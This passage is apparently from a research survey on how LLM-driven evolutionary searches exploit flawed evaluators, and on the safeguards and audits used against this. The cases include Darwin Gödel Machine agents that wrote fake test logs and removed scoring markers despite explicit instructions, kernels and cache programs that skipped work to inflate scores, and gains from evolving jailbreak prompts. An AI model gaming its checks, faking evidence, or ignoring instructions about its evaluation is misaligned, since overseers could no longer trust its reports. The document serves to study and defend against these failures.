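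Sakana released the kernels along with the report, so outsiders could run them. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, one user measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to a bug in the code. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, credits a Twitter user with finding that some kernels had avoided the correctness check by exploiting the way the evaluation code handled memory. By 24 February Sakana had confirmed that this happened "in a number of cases", in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

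That phrase could cover five kernels or fifty. A kernel that skips its work looks extremely fast, so the largest speed-ups were the most doubtful, and the median was probably less affected. Exploits could also spread, because the system could put a kernel that had wrongly passed the check into the next prompt as the best example to follow, or retrieve it as an example for related tasks. It is unclear whether any exploit spread this way.

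Sakana AI's *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* says that existing benchmarks had exploitable loopholes and tested kernels under too few conditions. To fix this, it introduces a more varied benchmark, robust-kbench, and adds language models that look for incorrect kernels. The revised abstract still says that evolved kernels outperform PyTorch's in practical applications, but it drops the earlier figures.

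### The Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination test

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an archive of self-rewriting coding agents, sometimes claimed to have used a tool when they hadn't. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes one agent that wrote a fake log of its unit tests running and passing. The log became part of the text the agent worked from, and the agent later treated its changes as tested.

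The developers tried to fix the fault with the same evolutionary method, aiming for agents that report only the tools they have used. To score the agents, they added special markers to the record of tool use and wrote a function that relied on those markers to detect false claims.

Many of the resulting changes addressed the problem. In some cases, though, the agent removed the markers despite explicit instructions not to, and the function then reported success. One such agent got a perfect score. The developers noticed because the system records every change to every agent, so they could read what the high scorers had done. Sakana AI says the exploit was easy to detect in this instance, but that preventing such behaviour needs more work.

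Zhang and colleagues had prevented agents from editing how parents were chosen and how the archive was run, but agents could still change the markers. The score therefore depended on evidence that the agent itself produced. The written instruction did not stop the agent from changing the markers, and the record of changes revealed this only after the agent had earned its score.

### Load balancing and other systems problems

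In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three open-source systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve) on ten problems in computer systems research. They describe exploits on four of the problems.

The most striking one involved a *mixture-of-experts* model, which consists of many sub-networks called experts and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Popular experts need several copies, and an operator has to distribute the copies so that no chip is overloaded. The goal was a program that redistributes them quickly and evenly when demand shifts. The score was the average of two terms, one for the program's speed and one for balance:

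balance = average load per chip / load on the busiest chip

Two chips with loads of 60 and 40 have a balance (average load divided by highest load) of 50/60, or 0.83. Moving 10 units of work from the first chip to the second raises the balance to 1, but so does discarding 20 units from the first. One evolved program achieved a high balance by giving zero weight to 97 per cent of the experts. In a model with 256 experts, that would leave about eight in use.

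Cheng and colleagues corrected the evaluator by requiring at least one copy of every expert. With that rule in place, the best evolved program balanced the load as well as a proprietary program from a leading AI laboratory and ran 13 times faster, taking 1.5 milliseconds instead of 19.5. Cheng and colleagues say they could readily understand the programs in their case studies, which makes such a flaw easier to catch, because anyone who reads a program that ignores nearly every expert will see the problem.

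The other three exploits were similar:

- In a search for better teams of agents, some candidates skipped a stage of the evaluation and scored well without doing the whole task.
- A program for placing models on chips removed the memory limit it was supposed to respect.
- A program for sending data between cloud providers left some of the data out, which cut its apparent cost by 90 per cent.

In most of these cases, as with the CUDA kernels, the score measured efficiency on the assumption that the program would do the whole job. Skipping work is usually the quickest way to improve such a score, so a search for speed or low cost needs a strict check that nothing is missing. The memory and data exploits appeared when the language model could rewrite whole files. Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were more frequent and subtler with whole-file rewrites than with limited edits. The next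 section covers limits on edits.

### The search for Gemini monitoring probes

Google DeepMind uses *probes* to detect attempts to use its Gemini models for cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that judges a request from the model's internal activity while the model processes it. This takes far less compute than having a second language model read the request. A good probe catches attacks, even when they are buried in very long prompts or disguised by *jailbreaks* (wording that gets round a model's safeguards), and almost never flags harmless requests.

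*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for better probe designs. Each design's score was the worst of several weighted error rates on validation data. Starting from a working design, the search tried about 2,500 others and closed roughly half the gap in test error between the starting probe and the best possible one.

The test results improved less than the search's own score had suggested. Training starts from random numbers, so the same design can produce a better or worse probe each time. Some designs scored well because of a lucky start, and Kramár and colleagues attribute much of a large early improvement to this luck. They reduced the problem by having the evaluator train each candidate from several random starts. The final design was still a real improvement. When they trained each design 100 times and kept the probe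 that did best on validation data, the final design beat the starting design on the test in over 96 per cent of resampled comparisons.

Their detailed results also suggest some overspecialisation. The search's score left out jailbreaks.

| Test measure | Starting design | Early winner | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted error | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Attacks missed in long prompts | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
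| Attacks missed with known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |
| Attacks missed when a model disguised them as stories | 43.4% | 28.1% | 27.6% |

The search almost eliminated the starting probe's worst weakness, long prompts, which the search's score covered. Meanwhile, the probes became much worse at catching known jailbreaks, though the overall error doesn't show this. A probe that the team designed by hand avoided this trade-off, missing only 2.4 per cent of the jailbreak attacks and 3.0 per cent of the attacks in long prompts, with almost the same overall error as the final evolved design. Kramár and colleagues retrained the evolved designs on a different mixture of data before this test, which may account for part of the change in their error rates.

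The same team also used AlphaEvolve to improve the prompts they use to attack their own safeguards. Some winning prompts won by crashing the server, because the evaluator counted a missing reply as a successful attack. The team changed it to count as a failure, and they report that such surprises were common. They advise starting with a short run and comparing its winners on measures that the search does not optimise. They then repair the evaluator before starting a longer run.

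### What AlphaEvolve's users told interviewers

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (May 2026) provides the most direct testimony on how often people encounter exploits. Its researchers followed and interviewed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. Evolved programs could not modify the evaluation code, but they could still return false information to it. One participant described a program that defined its own list type and changed how its length was reported, so the evaluator's correctly written length check received a false value.

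Another said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Closing the loopholes took a lot of effort, according to a third comment. Having a language model check the set-up for known weaknesses before each launch helped, but exploits still commonly emerged during the runs. Participants therefore worked much as the Gemini team did. They started an experiment, looked at its output, changed the set-up and started again, and only later let a version run for several days.

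They rarely found exploits by reading the programs, which could exceed 1,000 lines. They mostly looked at how the score progressed and at the mathematical objects the programs built, often as pictures. This works well in geometry, where an expert can see that something is wrong with an arrangement of points. It would work less well for a prompt or an agent, whose output may be thousands of ordinary-looking replies.

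These users had a different problem with luck from the prompt optimisers described earlier. One of them couldn't tell whether a good result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". When a problem has an exact score, a valid record counts even if it was found by luck, but the distinction matters when the mathematician wants an idea that carries over to other problems.

All the study's authors work at Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaEvolve and so has little reason to exaggerate its faults. The participants were in regular contact with the developers, so people working without that help may overlook more.

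### Cache programs that kept everything

As a language model processes a text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every token (a word or part of a word). For long texts, this *KV cache* can take up as much memory as the model itself. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved programs that choose which entries to keep, aiming to discard most of the cache while losing little accuracy. They scored each program by the model's accuracy on RULER, a set of tasks on long texts, after the program had trimmed the cache.

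This became one of the best-documented cases in August 2026, when Poudel and colleagues traced two failures step by step. In the first, two of four 500-edit runs scored 95.6, the same as a model that keeps its whole cache, which should not be possible for a program that discards most of it. Poudel and colleagues inspected the two programs and found that they discarded nothing. A tiny edit had removed the step that cuts the list of entries to the permitted size, and the evaluator did not check the list's length.

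They restored the missing step in both programs, added the check and tested them again at a harsher setting, with 88 per cent of the cache discarded instead of 83. The two programs had scored the same with the exploit, but now one scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. The first was close to the best existing method in the comparison, which scored 70.6, and the second was nearly useless. When a program keeps every entry, how it ranks them doesn't affect its score, so selection no longer removes edits that harm the ranking.

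The second failure occurred in a run of 1,500 edits with a population divided among 12 islands. By edit 1,073, the search had produced a legitimate program that scored 90.7, within about half a point of the best legitimate program in the whole project. By edit 1,264, a program with the same exploit as before had taken first place with 95.6. It came from a different line of descent, and the search did not retain the legitimate program. Poudel and colleagues report the program from edit 1,073 as the run's result and treat the later score as an error.

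This time the harmful edit was in a part of the file that comments marked as off limits. OpenEvolve did not enforce the marks, and its standard prompt did not mention them. The run's evaluator evidently lacked the length check too. Poudel and colleagues now treat an output of the wrong size as invalid instead of scoring it, so a program that keeps everything can't enter the archive. They also propose that the software reject edits outside the marked area.

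They expect stronger models to respect such markers more often, even without enforcement. That may be true, but some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents removed the markers despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone.

Poudel and colleagues describe eight completed runs of 500 or 1,500 edits each, about 5,000 edits in total. This exploit came first in three of the runs, so it arose at least once per 1,700 edits or so, close to the rate of one in 1,000 assumed in the earlier examples.

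### Single finds, takeovers and ordinary overfitting

These reports usually describe only the winning program, so they rarely show whether an exploit had spread through most of the population. The load balancer that ignored most experts may have been one candidate among hundreds. Agents removed their markers in "some cases", which could be several separate discoveries or several descendants of one agent. The three cache runs with the same exploit found it independently, since they did not exchange programs. Fixing the evaluator would therefore have protected the next run, while deleting the exploit's descendants in one run would not.

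The long cache run comes closest to a documented takeover, because the exploit replaced the best legitimate program and the search then lost that program. But Poudel and colleagues report only on the highest-scoring programs. About 12 per cent of the run's edits, or roughly 180, produced programs that entered the archive, and showing a takeover would require data on how many of these contained the exploit as the run progressed.

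The repair depends on how far the exploit has spread. If it has appeared in only one variant, the designer can delete that variant, fix the evaluator and score the others again. If it has taken over the population, few useful variants remain, and it is better to go back to a version of the population saved before the exploit appeared. AlphaEvolve's users often restarted with a changed set-up anyway, which limits the damage from a takeover but wastes the computation already spent on the run.

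Overfitting needs a different repair. For one problem, Cheng and colleagues evolved policies for finishing jobs by a deadline on cheap cloud computers that the provider can withdraw at any moment. When they scored policies on a single pattern of availability, the evolved policies did worse on other patterns. Scoring on varied patterns reduced the problem. The evaluator had measured costs correctly, but the policies had adapted to too narrow a set of conditions.

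The cloud policies scored lower on new patterns, but the load balancer that ignored most experts would have kept its high score on new traffic. The Gemini probes also needed a different kind of test, because new examples of the same kinds of attack would not have revealed their weakness against jailbreaks.

More feedback can also encourage overfitting. On the cloud problem, Cheng and colleagues gave the language model three amounts of feedback on its results. It cut costs by 7.7 per cent when it received only the overall cost, by 13.0 per cent when it also received the five worst cases, and by 10.2 per cent when it received a full breakdown. They attribute the smaller saving with the full breakdown to overfitting, though runs of the same search could also differ by this much.

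Noise also led GEPA to reject valid proposals in their study. On a network-control task where the same program could score differently each time, its small-batch test rejected 89 to 97 per cent of all proposals. A search that rejects this many barely progresses, and its log contains no suspicious winning program to investigate.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. They had asked researchers for surprises, and a creature that scores well by falling over is more surprising than a prompt that does 5 points worse on new questions. Later reports have the same bias. They mostly cover exploits and give little attention to inflation, which appeared repeatedly in experiments on small test sets.

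Most of the cases also lack a denominator, the number of searches in which a failure could have occurred. Cheng and colleagues come closer than most, reporting exploits on at least four of ten problems, but they ran each problem many times and don't say how many runs produced an exploit. Exploits appeared in three of the cache project's eight runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9 to 76 per cent, even if those runs were typical of such searches. They may not be, since a team that found no exploits would have had no reason to describe its runs in such detail. The AlphaEvolve study logged the settings and candidate programs of all 2,300 experiments, which would have allowed a count, but it reports only that exploits were frequent.

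The reports can include only failures that somebody noticed, and most of these were obvious: a perfect score suddenly appeared, a cost fell by 90 per cent, or a compressed model performed as well as the uncompressed original. An exploit that adds 3 points is easier to miss because it looks like ordinary progress. Lehman and colleagues add that researchers who do notice a bug usually fix it and rerun the experiment, so the failure never reaches the published paper. Estimating how common exploits are would require checking a random sample of winners, including those with normal-looking scores.

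## Trials of protected evaluators

In most of the cases above, designers repaired the evaluator after the search had selected a variant that exploited it. They can also act earlier, by inspecting variants before any become parents, keeping the evaluator out of the search's reach or restricting what a variant may change. Researchers have tested these safeguards much less thoroughly than acceptance rules, often with only two or three runs of each version.

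### A second agent that inspects programs

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) introduces Vesper, a program search in which coding agents write the variants. Once a variant has a score, a second agent reads its code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Variants flagged as exploits can't become parents.

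The task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. Each setting had two runs of up to 40 million tokens each. A cheap OpenAI model, gpt-5.1-codex-mini, always did the checking.

| Model writing the programs | Second agent | Programs per run | Flagged | Highest score | Highest valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
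| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 452 | – | over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

A score of 10 billion is impossible because the circles' total area can't exceed the square's, which limits the sum of the radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. The second agent's check kept such scores out of first place. Ishibashi and colleagues say the check improved results with the stronger model, but the best valid score was the same with and without it. In other runs, where the agents could also consult a database of past attempts, the check flagged 16.6 per cent of programs, and the best valid score was slightly lower with the check (2.63110) than without it (2.63599).

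The exploits may have done little harm because the task was too easy. The stronger model matched the best human result after using about a tenth of the budget, which left little progress for an exploit to disrupt. For this task, rejecting any score above 2.88 would also have removed the impossible scores with almost no extra work, though it would miss an exploit with a plausible score.

The check used part of the budget, and the stronger model produced a quarter fewer programs in runs that included it. Ishibashi and colleagues also attribute the weaker model's lower scores to this use of the budget. But that model produced only 8 per cent fewer programs, and with two runs per setting the difference could be due to chance.

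They didn't measure how many honest programs the second agent flagged or how many exploits it missed. Across four runs with the weaker model, including two with the database, the second agent flagged none of about 376 programs, so its false-alarm rate on programs of that kind is probably below 1 per cent. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain most of the flags on the stronger model's programs, unless those programs are much harder to judge.

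The rate of missed exploits is more worrying. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026), a study of judge models in skill optimisation, argues that a model can evaluate answers only about as well as it can solve the problem. If so, a cheap checker will miss the most exploits when a stronger model writes the programs, which is also when Vesper had the most of them.

### An evaluator the search cannot edit

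*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEvo, a system that protects its evaluator from the agents that submit variants to it. One agent can produce the variants while another periodically rewrites the instructions and tools the first uses. Both can submit variants for scoring, but neither can read the evaluator's code, open hidden test files or write official scores. The surrounding harness enforces these limits and keeps a searchable record of every variant.

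Zhang, Gu and colleagues tested the harness on an exercise from Anthropic that asks for a faster program for a simulated chip. The score is the number of clock cycles the program takes, so lower is better. The full system reached 1,138 cycles without exploiting the evaluator. When they removed the harness, two of three runs exploited the evaluator and produced no valid result, while the third reached 1,167 cycles. In three other runs, they kept the harness but removed the second agent's written skills. None of those runs exploited the evaluator, but the best reached only 1,407 cycles.

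This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only seven runs, counting the full system as one. If two of the seven would have turned to exploits with or without the harness, both would have been among the three runs without it by chance about one time in seven. Removing the harness also removed the record of past variants and the organised workspace, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of protecting the evaluator.

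Protecting the evaluator's code doesn't protect the information it receives, as AlphaEvolve's users found.

*Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that improve agent harnesses, also keeps the parts the search may edit separate from those that determine the score. The agent being improved never receives reference answers, marking criteria or the judge's instructions. The system improving it sees answers to the validation tasks, but its written instructions forbid it to pass on protected evidence. This instruction is presumably a weaker protection, since some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents ignored an explicit instruction about their own evaluator.

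### Limited edits and whole-file rewrites

Cheng and colleagues found more frequent and subtler exploits with whole-file rewrites than with limited edits, which apply only to a marked block of the program. They attributed the difference to how much of the program the language model could edit. In their model-placement problem, the memory limit could sit outside the marked block, but a whole-file rewrite could change it. They give no counts for either kind of edit, so the size of the difference is unknown.

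Cheng and colleagues also suggest limiting how many lines an edit may change, which they compare to the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point in reinforcement learning. The comparison is loose, because that penalty measures how far the model's behaviour has moved, and a one-line edit can completely change what a program does. In the search for cache programs, a tiny edit removed the size limit. Restricting where edits may be made therefore seems more useful than restricting their length, as long as software enforces the boundary.

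Limited edits also make it harder to find a program with a different structure. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with limited edits and switching to whole-file rewrites when the search needs more variety. Before switching, designers should remove from the file any code that doesn't need to evolve.

### Google's advice to AlphaEvolve users

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a help page for AlphaEvolve users, first discusses badly balanced scores. If a score is a weighted sum of several measures, the search may raise one and ignore the others. Google Cloud suggests giving the favored measure less weight, which may take two or three trial runs to get right.

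A search may also favour programs that break a constraint if the penalty is too small. For example, a program that gains 5 points by breaking a rule with a 3-point penalty still comes out 2 points ahead. Google Cloud advises making the penalty much larger and, if that fails, telling the model that solutions that break the constraint are invalid whatever their score.

The evaluator may also give some programs falsely high scores. To prevent this, Google Cloud recommends fixed random seeds and a final test of the winners on held-out data. Fixed seeds make scores repeatable, but a variant that happens to suit those seeds keeps its advantage throughout the search. The held-out test should expose such a variant, but not an exploit that works on any data.

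The remaining advice is mostly about automatic checks:

- Reject programs that call certain system functions.
- Confirm that code outside the editable block is unchanged.
- Run each program twice on the same input and compare the outputs.
- Look into running times that are too short to be credible.
- Keep the scoring code in a separate file that the model can't see.

Google Cloud reports no tests of these measures. The second measure would have stopped the exploit in the long cache run, because the exploit changed code that the file marked as off limits.

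Cheng and colleagues prefer to give invalid programs a low score instead of discarding them, because a broken program may contain a good idea. In one of their searches, a program that timed out after 600 seconds became the best of the run after an automatic retry repaired it. A search could repair programs that crash or run too slowly and still reject those that fail a check against exploits.

### Skills that gamed a rubric

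Most of these protections assume that a program can check the result. For a task such as writing a report, a language model usually marks the result against a *rubric*, a list of criteria. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) evolved the marking method along with the agent's skills. The marking method combines small detectors that each look for one kind of fault. The search adjusts the combination to agree with ten reference items, and a separate audit compares it with further reference items that the search never reads.

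On report writing, the evolved skills exploited flaws in the rubric, and an independent judge detected this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues fixed the problem by adding one detector. A judge that knew the task then preferred the evolved reports to the original ones in 77 per cent of the pairs where it chose a winner. This suggests that the reports really improved, although the judge could have missed other exploits.

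When Zhang, Wang and colleagues removed the safeguards based on the reference items, the marking method became an empty check. *DecoEvo*, another method that evolves rubrics, addresses a closely related problem. A search that keeps rubric changes that raise the agent's current score can appear to make progress just by making the rubric easier.

Telling the model that writes a rubric to penalise overclaiming helps only a little. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) added one sentence with this instruction and measured how often an answer could exploit the resulting rubrics on 45 hard tasks. The rate fell from 36 to 22 per cent for Claude Opus 5, from 42 to 36 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67 to 49 for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the three comparisons. Reference rubrics that followed each task's ground truth were never exploitable,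 but this was partly guaranteed because the same ground truth determined what counted as an exploit.

### DarwinX's browser audit

The best evidence that evolution doesn't have to lead to more exploits comes from DarwinX, the Salesforce system that accepts a new harness only if it preserves most of what its parent could do. Zhang, Dai and colleagues used it to evolve a harness for an agent that works in web applications such as email and invoicing. The agent controls the browser by writing code, which gives it more ways to take shortcuts than clicking would.

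During the search, a language model judged performance on 300 artificial tasks. Zhang, Dai and colleagues then tested the original and evolved harnesses on 1,260 other tasks in ten applications, with programs checking the results. The underlying model was GPT-5.5 throughout.

They also audited how the agent had reached each result. A run was valid if the agent used only information available to an ordinary user of the application and made changes through the application's own functions. A program analysed the agent's code and flagged suspicious runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the flagged runs against the same rules and left unresolved cases for people. The audit covered about 99 per cent of runs.

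| Measure | Original harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Success before the audit | 53.0% | 94.4% |
| Success with invalid runs counted as failures | 43.5% | 93.0% |
| Confirmed invalid runs | 293 | 17 |
| Invalid runs that had passed the test | 120 | 17 |
| Runs with a blocked attempt at a shortcut | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Runs left for human review | 5.1% | 0.1% |

The audit raised the measured improvement from 41.4 to 49.5 points because it removed far more successes from the original harness. A stricter count that also excluded unresolved and unaudited successes gave success rates of 41.9 and 92.9 per cent.

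Of the original harness's invalid runs, 155 accessed the evaluation system, 97 used private information from the host computer, 26 used security exploits and 15 altered the application's data directly. The evolved harness had no invalid runs of the first three kinds, but it had 17 that altered data directly, all in one application.

The audit could have missed some shortcuts, because its second stage covered only the runs flagged in the first, and Zhang, Dai and colleagues don't give an error rate. But the evolved harness had 623 more valid successes than the original, so undetected shortcuts could explain the improvement only if they affected hundreds of runs.

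The search's own score didn't overstate progress either. Two intermediate versions scored 38.4 and 34.4 per cent on the artificial tasks, compared with 19.7 per cent for the original, and the gain on the test tasks was much larger.

It is less clear why the shortcuts disappeared. The original prompt told the agent to use only the visible interface. The evolved prompt allows the application's own functions as a fallback, so an agent that gets stuck has a legitimate alternative to a shortcut. It also tells the agent to check that its changes have been saved, and four new skills have the agent work out exactly what the task requires before acting. However, Zhang, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that guards operating while the agent runs may also have contributed, and no experiment separates the effect of the guards from the effect of the evolved changes.

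They also credit their selection method, because a variant's gains must hold up in repeated tests, but a reliable exploit would pass those tests too. The scoring used during the search may have mattered more. A language model judged the artificial tasks, so tampering with the benchmark's scoring system probably didn't raise a variant's score during the search, and selection would not have favoured it.

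This was a single search, so it shows only that decay isn't inevitable. A second audit found similarly little cheating on Terminal-Bench, where reviewers confirmed a shortcut in one of 370 successful runs.

### Checks inside and outside the loop

The main objection to all these safeguards is that any check used in selection becomes part of the proxy. The search then favours variants that score highly and pass the check, including those that use exploits the check misses.

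Suppose again that one variant in 1,000 has an exploit that earns full marks, and that a check catches 90 per cent of such variants. One variant in 10,000 then gets through with an exploit. A batch of 1,000 contains such a variant 10 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent without the check. The chance returns to 63 per cent in a batch of 10,000, so the check allows a search ten times as large at the same risk.

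Evolution weakens this protection further, because components usually inherit their parents' exploits, and a check that missed an exploit in the parent will probably miss it in the offspring too. A check that catches 90 per cent of new exploits may therefore catch almost none in a lineage that has already passed.

Checks inside the loop can still be useful. *Position* (2026), which argues for evolving agents after deployment, removed four parts of such a system one at a time. Performance fell most without the step that validates changes before accepting them, because brittle and overfitted changes accumulated. But after thousands of variants have competed to pass a check, a high score on it is much weaker evidence of quality than it was at the start.

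A check that never influences selection doesn't lose its value in this way, since the search gets no reward for passing it. The independent judge in the rubric study caught a fault that the score had missed. DarwinX's audit found that 120 of the original harness's 668 apparent successes were invalid. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026), a judge that read only the text of evolved skills, not their results, picked the better skill in 108 of 126 pairs, compared with about 63 expected from guessing. The pairs reuse skills, so they amount to fewer than 126 separate tests, and they measure general quality more than exploits.

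An outside check also has to be free of the evaluator's flaw, and a different judge model may still share it. *ImpossibleRubrics* gave the same answers and rubrics to three Claude models, and the verdict on whether an exploit had succeeded was the same in all 60 cases. Only ten of these contained an exploit, but the result suggests that changing the judge adds little if the criteria stay the same. Similarly, in CrossFit, a separate solver helped only when it had trained on different documents.

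A check can also be reliable on familiar outputs and fail on new ones. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a revised rubric that passed its acceptance test but then approved only 70.8 per cent of correct reports in new settings, down from 95.8 per cent. Designers often monitor a judge by having it re-mark a fixed set of labelled examples. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that this can detect a change in the judge but not errors that arise only on a new agent's outputs. To detect those errors, someone has to label a sample of the new agent's outputs.

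Designers can also bring an outside check into the loop without meaning to. If they change the evaluator after every run in response to the check's results, later variants are indirectly selected to pass the check. The detector that repaired the report rubric became part of the score, so the score alone could no longer show whether later skills exploited that detector too. A designer who expects many rounds of repair therefore needs new outside checks, or at least one saved for the final version.

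## Audits of published gains

Auditors take results that researchers reported as successes and score them again with a repaired evaluator, a fairer comparison or different tasks. Unlike case reports, which start from a failure that somebody noticed, audits cover every result in a set, including the ones that looked normal, so auditors can count how many fail.

### One sentence in place of an evolved prompt

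Papers on evolving prompts and skills sometimes report gains of 10 to 40 points, far more than luck usually adds. Zeng and colleagues had found that common selection methods were no better than chance at picking the better of two skills. To find out where the large gains come from, they tested prompts and skills released with GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, and others they had evolved themselves, on twelve benchmarks with three models.

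For each benchmark, a language model flagged instructions in the evolved text that might explain the gain. The researchers checked these by hand, picked the one that seemed most responsible and wrote it as a single rule. They added the rule to the original prompt, changed nothing else, and did not revise it after seeing the results. Across 27 pairs of model and benchmark with gains above 3 points, the rule recovered a median of 90 per cent of the gain.

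Many of the rules worked because of flawed grading. The grader for SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, read formulas without calculating them, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. The rule for this benchmark told the agent to write values instead. Zeng and colleagues then repaired the scoring of eight benchmarks, either by restoring the official version or by having two language models judge whether an answer meant the same as the reference. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

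These are the scores for the smallest model, GPT-5.4 nano:

| Benchmark | Original | Evolved | Original plus one rule | Original, repaired scoring | Evolved, repaired scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33.5 | 64.6 | 62.5 | 58.0 | 64.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 32.0 | 87.3 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 87.7 |
| DocVQA (questions about documents) | 61.0 | 82.0 | 79.9 | 88.3 | 88.1 |
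| HotpotQA (questions needing several articles) | 40.2 | 63.6 | 58.4 | 77.0 | 82.8 |
| LiveMathematicianBench (research maths) | 29.0 | 56.1 | 28.3 | 49.6 | 47.9 |

Zeng and colleagues call all the flaws "evaluation shortcuts", but they differ in an important way. On AIME 2025 the model could already solve most of the problems, but the marking program accepted only a bare integer and so rejected its answers. The evolved prompt led the model to answer in that form. This isn't cheating, and it is useful to anyone who has to use that program, but it doesn't make the model better at maths.

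In 85 of LiveMathematicianBench's 177 multiple-choice questions, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. This option is always the right answer, so a model can exploit the pattern to get all 85 questions right without reading the mathematics. The table's repaired scores exclude these questions, and the evolved skill then does slightly worse than the original.

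### Gains that survived the repair

In seven of the 27 pairs, the single rule recovered only about half the gain or less. On HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark that requires several searches, it recovered 43 and 41 per cent of the gain with two of the models, because the evolved prompt had improved the searches in more than one way. On LiveMathematicianBench, the models often did not follow the rule. Given the rule, GPT-5.4 nano chose the leaked option on 4 per cent of the questions where that option was correct. Given the full evolved skill, which gave reasons to choose that option and repeated the instruction before the final answer, it chose it on 67 per cent.

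Some gains also remained under the repaired scoring. On HotpotQA, GEPA's prompt still led by 5.5 to 7.6 points because it retrieved more of the relevant articles. A similar lead remained on SpreadsheetBench, but it was less impressive because it came partly from agents avoiding functions that the repaired grader's software couldn't calculate.

The median of 0.8 points covers only the 22 pairs for which Zeng and colleagues had a repaired evaluation. They found no flaw in the other four benchmarks, where gains of 2.7 to 18.3 points still stand. A single rule also reproduced most of the gain on some of these benchmarks, so a real improvement can be simple. When they evolved harnesses for household tasks, two methods gained 16 to 32 points with the two stronger models. The original agent had kept only the last two steps of its history, and one run gained 29 points by changing only that setting.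 Finding such a fault is useful to a developer, but it provides little evidence about whether a search can accumulate many small improvements.

A search finds a flaw in a grader much more often when exploiting it raises the score more. Writing values instead of formulas added about 30 points under the original SpreadsheetBench grader, and all eight runs of one method discovered this. Under the repaired grader it added about 6 points, and only two of 12 evolved skills kept the behaviour.

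A second audit found a similar result in software testing. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) examined test inputs that a model had evolved to expose faulty programs. The search compared each faulty program with one reference program, but two correct programs can disagree, for example when a problem has several right answers. With one reference, evolution appeared to beat one-shot generation by 10.6 and 13.4 points with the two models. When compared against a panel of accepted programs, the same tests were 0.02 and 1.5 points worse than one-shot generation. On a separate set of problems, only about 2 points of an apparent 12-point gain remained. Adding one more reference program was enough to reveal most of the overstatement, cutting the apparent gains to about 4 points.

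### Evolution and independent sampling at equal cost

An evolved program may be better than the original and still be a poor use of money. Researchers often compare evolution with *independent sampling*, in which a model writes each program from scratch using the task description, and researchers keep the best one. They usually give both methods the same number of tries.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, argue that comparing evolutionary search with independent sampling at an equal number of tries gives sampling too few tokens. An evolutionary prompt includes the current program and part of the archive, so each try in their logs used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. They compared 600 logged runs of the model gpt-5-mini, 40 for each combination of three search methods and five tasks,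 with sampling that used the same number of tokens, which gave sampling about six times as many tries as evolution. They also checked whether the leading programs had done the whole task.

| Task | Evolution's lead over sampling at equal tokens | Runs whose best program failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 23 to 28% | 0 of 120 |
| Sending data between cloud regions | −1 to 5% | 4 of 113 |
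| Circle packing | 1 to 4% | 0 of 120 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 2 to 4% | 3 of 120 |
| Serving requests to language models | about 0% | 22 of 120 |

With equal tokens, evolution won by 5 per cent or less, or lost narrowly, in 12 of the 15 combinations. Switching from equal tries to equal tokens explains little of this, because 11 combinations were already within 5 per cent with equal tries, and the switch reduced evolution's average lead only from 9 per cent to 7 per cent.

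A small percentage gain can be a large improvement. On circle packing, the highest valid scores in the four main settings of the Vesper trial differed by only 0.3 per cent, so a lead of 4 per cent could be the difference between an ordinary packing and a record.

The Heilbronn problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think evolution does well on this problem because editing a good arrangement keeps producing better ones, while on the other tasks starting from scratch works almost as well.

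They call their margins lower bounds because they ran out of samples before evolution stopped improving. Their 8,000 samples per task used 28 to 48 million tokens, so the comparison used only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. By then, doubling the number of samples improved the best one by 0 to 3.6 per cent, while the evolutionary searches were still improving. A larger budget would probably widen evolution's lead, but this argument doesn't apply to a designer with a small budget.

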